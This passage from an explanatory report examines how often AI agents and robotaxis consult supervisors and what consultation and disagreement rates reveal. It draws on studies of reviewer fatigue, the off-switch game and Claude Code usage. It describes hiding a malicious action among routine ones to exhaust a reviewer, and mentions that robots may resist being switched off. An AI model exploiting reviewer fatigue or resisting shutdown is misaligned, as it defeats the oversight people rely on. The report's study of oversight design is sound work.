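Elfeki and colleagues use the idea to train a model, giving it 0.3 points for a question about an unresolved gap and taking away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Under these rewards, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful, leaving aside a further reward for the share of gaps found by the end. The training improved precision, recall and task completion, and a model trained on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks. If a human colleague had little time, a developer could raise the penalty so that the model asked only when a question was more likely to be useful.

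### Limiting missed help instead of setting a price

It can be difficult to put a price on a mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, instead let the user set a limit on how often the agent may miss help that it needed. The agent then asks as rarely as possible within that limit:

minimise Pr(agent asks)

subject to Pr(agent acts alone, given that help would have improved the result) ≤ ε

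For decisions with a right answer, an improved result is a correction. The refund agent's consultations produced 210 corrections. If 70% of the 180 changes expected among the other claims were also corrections, as before, the agent missed another 126. Its *missed-support error* is the share of all 336 corrections that it missed, which is 126 / 336, or 37.5%. The user chooses ε, the limit on this error. With a limit of 10%, the agent could miss no more than 33 of the 336 corrections.

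Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask for help whenever the probability that it would improve the result is above a threshold. Like the benefit in Zhang and colleagues' work, this probability depends on both the agent and the helper. The agent has to estimate it, and normally finds out whether help would have improved a result only by asking.

The algorithm therefore also has the agent request help in a small random share of the cases below the threshold, and the agent uses the answers. If that share is 5%, each sampled case in which help is useful represents about 20 similar cases, 19 of which the agent would have decided alone. When help is useful in a sampled case, the algorithm lowers the threshold so that the agent requests help more often. In cases above the threshold, the algorithm raises the threshold slightly if help is useful and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

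Over many cases, the algorithm keeps the missed-support error near or below the limit with high probability, even if the estimates are poor or the kinds of cases change. Poor estimates make the agent consult the supervisor more often than necessary.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm with three language models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and maths. They let each model decide when to ask for help, measured its missed-support error, and set the algorithm's limit to that error. The algorithm's estimates were best when it learned which kinds of question had benefited from help. With these estimates, it made fewer requests than the model had made on its own in all 12 combinations of model and task. When it used only the model's stated confidence, it sometimes made more.

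The limit covers help that the agent missed, but not advice that made a decision worse. In the refund example, the 60 decisions that advice made worse would count the same as consultations that changed nothing. This matters little when the helper is very reliable, but with a poor helper, the agent could stay within its limit while its accuracy fell.

A percentage limit can also make the agent ask many questions for very little benefit. If help would improve only ten of 10,000 decisions, a 10% limit requires the agent to ask about nine of them. If those cases are hard to recognise, it may have to ask about thousands of others to find them. With a price on each question, the agent would stop asking once the expected benefit fell below that price.

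The threshold determines the maximum number of requests the agent makes per expected improvement. For example, an agent that asks whenever help has at least a 5% chance of improving the result makes up to 20 requests for each expected improvement. Whoever sets the limit can calculate this ratio from the resulting threshold and consider whether one better decision is worth 20 interruptions.

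## Whether frequent consultation is a fault, a virtue or neither

A robotaxi can ask a remote operator for guidance when it meets something it can't interpret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that cars that ask often "still rely heavily on human intervention", which undermines their makers' claims of autonomy. By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) recommends training agents to stop and ask when they are uncertain, and calls this an important safety property. A high consultation rate could therefore be a fault or a virtue. It may also be neither, because the rate depends on how hard the work is, how much time and money advice takes, what triggers a request and how good the supervisor is.

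### Requests as a sign of weakness

Suppose the refund agent consulted the reviewer on nine claims in ten. The shop would be paying for two models to do the work of one, and if the reviewer went offline, the agent would have to stop or guess. The agent could still be highly accurate while the reviewer was available, so the shop might not notice the problem unless it checked the consultation rate.

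Frequent requests also make supervisors less attentive. In the experiment where Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into each tester's session, testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers who saw that many prompts may have differed from the others in ways other than tiredness, and Anthropic published the figures to support its own automated alternative. Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point used a mode that skips permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

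Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how tiredness could make a system with more oversight less safe. An automated guard gives a risk score to each of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The scores come from fixed rules and a real language model, but Turan simulated the reviewer with a formula:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

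The chance can't go above 100% or below 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, 70% of dangerous actions by the 40th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard sent for review:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
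|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that sends less than the safest share of actions for review lets too many dangerous ones through. If it sends more than that share, harmless actions tire the reviewer, who then misses more of the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. With a capacity of 25, if the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, the attack has a 40% chance of success after 50 routine actions. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack has no chance of success until after about 100 routine actions.

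The peak follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and never recover, so the simulation can't show whether real reviewers have such a peak or where it would be. The safest share is high partly because Turan chose difficult actions, two thirds of which needed approval or blocking. The safest share would presumably be much lower in ordinary work, where most actions are harmless.

The model also overestimates fresh reviewers, as Turan acknowledges. In the model, they catch everything, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts might have prevented the later decline, but most of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

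### Asking as a safety measure

An agent that doesn't ask has to fill gaps with assumptions. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ambig-SWE* that this can lead coding agents to misuse tools, waste computing resources and produce worse results. There is also a theoretical argument that an uncertain agent should want supervision, even if it cares only about the result.

The argument comes from the *off-switch game*, a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either let it act or switch it off. The robot doesn't know U, the value of its action to the person. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, the three options are worth:

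acting = E[U]

switching off = 0

waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person lets the action go ahead only when it is worth more than nothing. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth £10 and a 20% chance of costing £20. Acting is worth £4 on average, while waiting is worth £8.

The advantage depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it were sure the action was worth £10, waiting would gain nothing. It also depends on the person's judgment. If the person chose correctly 90% of the time, waiting would be worth £6.80, and below about 67% it would be worth less than acting. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites later work on the off-switch game, which found that even a robot that shares the person's goals may resist being switched off when the two have different information.

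The Oversight Game extends the idea to tasks with many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent has asked and the person is overseeing. In the main version, both players lose many points for an unsafe action and a few for each request and each act of oversight.

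Overman and Bayati prove that if the two players can avoid unsafe actions at all, they can do so with the least possible oversight, and neither can reduce oversight further by changing strategy alone without risking safety. They also prove that, in a more general class of games with similarly linked incentives, an agent that benefits from acting alone instead of asking can't make the person worse off by doing so, provided the person doesn't benefit from the questions themselves. A designer has to set up the rewards so that these conditions hold.

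A supervisor can make a system safer without being better at its task. In one experiment, Overman and Bayati trained a robot to cross a simulated grid, then added lava to its usual route. The supervisor could recognise danger but didn't know the robot's destination, and corrected it by choosing a safe move at random. The robot learned to consult the supervisor at 28% of steps and reached its goal without touching the lava.

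The main experiment used office and household tasks with unclear instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without an exact guest list. After training on 114 tasks, the agent was tested on 30 new ones and asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that with the right rewards, an agent can learn when to ask. However, a language model played the supervisor, and oversight at a risky step always prevented harm, whereas real supervisors make mistakes and don't always answer.

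If asking is a way to learn, the agent should need to ask less over time. Cohen and Hutter proved in 2020 that an idealised cautious learner can eventually do at least as well as its mentor while its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. For example, if refund claims come in 100 equally common kinds and the agent asks only the first time it meets each kind, it will ask about roughly 63 of the first 100 claims, 23 of the next 100 and 8 of the 100 after that. Frequent questions are therefore a good sign in a new agent but a bad sign in one that has handled the same kinds of claim for months. If customers start making new kinds of claim, the agent should ask more often again.

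### Difficulty, price, triggers and the supervisor

Even an agent that always asks at the right moments can have a high or low consultation rate, depending on its work. The agent from the Oversight Game would ask at about 28% of all steps if a quarter of them were risky. It would be just as careful if one in 20 were risky, but would ask at only about 9%.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so a team that started giving it harder work would probably see more questions even if the agent were improving. Many of its stops also have little to do with competence. In 35% of all stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access, which a better agent would still have to request.

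How often an agent consults a reviewer also depends on the reviewer's fee, what triggers a consultation, and the quality of the advice. If the fee doubles, a well-designed agent will ask less often, though it is no more capable than before. Fusion-MoA convened its specialists partly on a fixed schedule, so its number of consultations depended on the length of the task as well as on signs of trouble. An agent that learns from results should stop consulting a reviewer who gives bad advice, so a low rate can be a sign of a poor reviewer.

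Models also differ in how readily they ask. Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarises a test in which coding agents could ask about missing details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked on 69% of tasks, with about three questions each time, while Kimi K2.6 asked on 87%, with nearly nine questions per task. When they asked, Claude solved 66% of the tasks and Kimi 69%. The comparison is rough because they didn't ask on exactly the same tasks, but Kimi's extra questions don't seem to have helped much.

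### ARIA: the same amount of advice at different times

One way to test the three interpretations is to keep the agent, the adviser and the amount of advice the same and change only the timing. Sowietzki and colleagues did this with ARIA, the small controller that decides when their agent consults a stronger model. Its choice depends on how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. ARIA learned from practice runs whether to consult in each of the 24 possible combinations.

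During training, each consultation on software tasks carried a penalty equivalent to 0.029 solved tasks, so a consultation was worth making if it raised the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

The main test ran each approach three times on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In the table, the "coordinating model" is the language model that assigns work within the system, and the cost is the average for all 50 tasks.

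| When the agent gets advice | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| When the coordinating model chooses | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| At random | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| By fixed rules (at the start, at the end and when stuck) | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| When ARIA chooses | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| At every opportunity, up to 4 times | at most 4 | 34.0% | $21.39 |
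| At every opportunity, up to 10 times | nearly twice as many as ARIA | 54.7% | about $28 |
| The adviser does the whole task | none | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA consulted about as often as the systems that used random timing or fixed rules, but it solved 20 percentage points more tasks than the system with random timing. Consultation rates alone would have made the three systems look much the same. ARIA's 6.7-point lead over the fixed rules is less certain, because with 50 tasks it could be due to chance.

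The coordinating model rarely asked for advice, although the agent failed 82% of the tasks on its own. Its low consultation rate was therefore a sign of poor judgment about when to ask rather than of competence. 77% of its requests came in the last third of the task, compared with 47% of ARIA's. Even so, it solved about as many tasks as random timing did, with a sixth as many consultations.

More than half of ARIA's consultations took place just before the agent handed in its work. Sowietzki and colleagues estimated from the training runs, in which ARIA sometimes chose at random, that consulting at this point raised the chance of success by 54 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 85) if the latest output looked fine and the agent hadn't yet had advice. This probably explains why consulting at every opportunity did badly with a limit of four consultations. The agent would often have used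 them up before it got to the end.

With a limit of ten, constant consultation solved about three more of the 50 tasks than ARIA and cost about $6 more, or roughly $1.70 for each extra task. If the difference isn't due to chance, a company that valued a solved task at more than that would be better off with constant consultation.

#### Raising the price of advice

Sowietzki and colleagues also changed the penalty that ARIA puts on a consultation. When they multiplied it by 3.5, the number of consultations per task fell from 2.78 to 2.03, and the share of tasks solved fell from 48.0% to 34.0%. At five times the original penalty, the figures were 1.55 and 29.3%. They recalculated these policies from the original practice runs instead of training ARIA again, so full retraining might give different results.

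The agent and the adviser were the same at all three prices, so the drop in consultations doesn't mean the agent had become more competent. Consulting less was also a poor way to save money. At the highest price, the company would spend about $5.50 less on the 50 tasks but solve about nine fewer, a saving of about 60 cents for each task it no longer solved.

#### Weaker results elsewhere

The advantage of good timing was smaller on Terminal-Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks. Random timing solved 30.7%, while ARIA and the fixed rules both solved 34.7%, again with similar numbers of consultations. ARIA and the fixed rules each succeeded in 12 runs where the other failed. Consulting at every opportunity, up to four times, solved 35.3% but cost 12% more than ARIA.

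ARIA solved 93.3% of a set of customer-service tasks, compared with 85.8% for random timing and 83.3% for the fixed rules. Random timing led to 12% fewer consultations than ARIA, so the amount of advice may account for some of the gap between those two.

Raising the advice limit from four to ten increased success by 20.7 points on the software tasks and by 4.0 points on Terminal-Bench, but reduced it on the customer-service tasks. SURE-Act also did better when it intervened less. These results don't support a general rule that more consultation is better or worse.

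#### Advice that the agent ignored

A language model classified the main cause of each failed run. In 58% of ARIA's failures on the software tasks, the agent had received relevant advice but not acted on it. This share was 16% with random timing and 71% with up to ten consultations at every opportunity. Better timing and more advice had reduced other kinds of failure, mainly inadequate checking of the work, so ignored advice made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

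These percentages are approximate. A person checked 40 of the classifications and agreed with 35, but agreed with only 7 of the 10 from ARIA's runs. The agent might also have failed some of these tasks even if it had followed the advice, since the adviser working alone solved only 62%. Still, asking more often would do little for an agent that ignores good advice, so it would be better to look for ways to raise the adoption rate.

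### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

ARIA's tests compare ways of consulting another model, while Anthropic's usage data show how people's supervision of an agent changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

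Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but it isn't the only explanation. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. And the people who reached 750 sessions within a few months may have worked differently from the start.

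The size of the change is also open to interpretation. The interruption rate rose by 4 percentage points, which fits a headline in The Decoder that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", but that increase nearly doubled the rate.

Interruptions are a poor measure of the agent's mistakes. Anthropic reports that common reasons for interrupting were to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and because the user already had enough help to continue alone (7%). An agent could therefore cause fewer interruptions by working faster, without making better decisions.

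Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success makes it more likely that interventions fell because the agent needed less help, rather than because people had stopped paying attention. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average per session, and Claude judged whether each task succeeded. The staff may also have learned to give clearer instructions.

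These figures don't measure whether users stop the actions that would do serious harm. Experienced users who let the agent run might interrupt it mostly over minor matters, or they might catch dangers that they would have missed after approving a hundred routine prompts. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions both in sessions where users approve each action and in sessions where they let the agent run, then compare how many the users stopped.

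### The dispute over remote help for robotaxis

In February 2026, Senator Markey wrote to seven self-driving vehicle companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox). He asked how often their vehicles call for remote help and in what proportion of cases the answer changes the vehicle's driving plan. In the terms used for the refund agent, the first figure would be the consultation rate and the second would be roughly the disagreement rate multiplied by the adoption rate.

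All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles get help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote on Aurora's behalf that the frequency "varies" and that the company was confident in its procedures. May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves and that the companies have no standard way to count, so the figures wouldn't be comparable and could mislead.

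May Mobility has a point about comparisons, because very different events could each count as one request. Its remote staff can approve a vehicle's proposal to manoeuvre outside its usual behaviour, so a request may come from a car that already has a good plan. Tesla's staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. A vehicle might also send a request and then proceed without help before anyone answers.

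Ranking companies by requests per mile could also do harm because, as with California's disengagement reports, a company could improve its position by making its cars request help less often, including when they should request it.

But these are reasons to publish the figures with definitions rather than withhold them. Markey's office argues that lawmakers, regulators and the public need the figures to understand the risks and how autonomous the vehicles are. The request rate would help show how autonomous they are, especially if it were published with the reasons for the requests, but it would reveal much less about safety. According to Aurora, a truck that gets no answer performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If that works, frequent requests mean that the trucks would often be stuck without help, not that they would often crash. Markey also calls remote operators an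 "important redundancy mechanism", so he doesn't treat their use as only a weakness.

#### A wrong answer about a school bus

A request rate does not measure whether the supervisor's answers are correct, as an incident in January 2026 shows. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which was already monitoring self-driving vehicles that had illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas, published preliminary information about the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and other vehicles then went past. The car asked a remote operator whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The operator said no, and the car passed the bus.

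The operator's answer was wrong, but this would look like a success in a log of consultations, because the car was uncertain, asked a sensible question and got an answer. If the car would otherwise have stayed where it was, the operator turned a right decision into a wrong one, whereas if it would have followed the other vehicles anyway, the operator failed to correct a mistake. A reader can't tell which happened unless the log also records what the car would have done without an answer.

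All seven companies had told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His report says the incident casts doubt on this assurance, and it does show a limit to it. A car can reject an instruction to drive into an obstacle its sensors detect, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer about whether a bus is displaying its signals, since it requests help when it can't determine that itself.

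The report also criticises Waymo for using overseas operators, who make up half of its remote staff and don't need a US driving licence. If the operator was in Michigan, as School Bus Fleet reports, overseas staffing can't explain this mistake. One case doesn't show how often operators are wrong, but companies could estimate this by checking a random sample of recorded sessions.

The following figures would answer different questions about remote assistance:

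| Figure | What it would help to settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | How many remote staff a fleet needs, and how often its cars might get stuck if the connection failed | Whether the cars would be unsafe without help |
| Share of requests that change the driving plan | How often the staff affect what the cars do | Whether the changes are improvements |
| Share of answers that are wrong | How reliable the staff are | Whether the cars act on the wrong answers |
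| Share of dangerous answers that the car rejects | Whether the companies' assurance is true | How often staff give dangerous answers |

If regulators could demand only one figure from each company, the share of wrong answers would be more useful for safety than the number of requests. But regulators need both figures to calculate the number of wrong answers. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a fleet that makes 1,000 requests a week gets one wrong answer a week, and a fleet that makes 100,000 gets 100.

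### Reading consultation and disagreement together

A consultation rate is easier to interpret alongside a disagreement rate. When the refund agent asks often, it may be too cautious if the reviewer nearly always confirms its plan. If the reviewer usually recommends something else, the agent probably needs either the help or a better reviewer.

Each combination of the two rates has several possible explanations. The table below lists the most likely ones and the measurements that can distinguish between them. "High" and "low" are relative to the same system's past results on similar work, or to another system doing the same work with the same definition of a decision point.

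| Consultation | Disagreement | Possible explanations | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent is weak at the work in general. | Run a random audit of the decisions the agent made without advice. Disagreement will be high there too, and a later check will show that the agent was wrong. |
| | | The work is hard, and the agent asks at the right moments. | Run a random audit. Disagreement will be much lower than in the consultations. |
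| | | The supervisor is unreliable or applies a different standard. | Have an independent specialist check who was right in a sample of disagreements. |
| High | Low | The agent is competent but too cautious, or advice is too cheap. | Make consultation unavailable for a random share of tasks. Results will hardly change. |
| | | A fixed schedule triggers the consultations. | Record the trigger for each one, and compare scheduled requests with the agent's own. |
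| | | The supervisor approves plans without checking them. | Plant known errors, or ask for the supervisor's decision before revealing the agent's plan. |
| | | Confirmation keeps the agent from abandoning good plans. | Make consultation unavailable for a random share of tasks. Results will get worse. |
| Low | High | The agent asks only when it needs help. | Run a random audit. Disagreement will be rare. |
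| | | The agent is overconfident and misses many occasions to ask. | Run a random audit. Disagreement will be common, and the supervisor will usually be right. |
| | | Advice is expensive, or the agent has used up its allowance. | Lower the price or raise the limit, and check whether both consultations and results improve. |
| Low | Low | The agent is competent and rarely needs help. | Have an independent specialist check a random sample of all decisions. There will be few errors. |
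| | | The agent asks about easy decisions and not about hard ones. | Run a random audit. Disagreement will be higher than in the consultations. |
| | | The agent and the supervisor make the same mistakes. | Have a specialist with better information check decisions on which the two agreed. |
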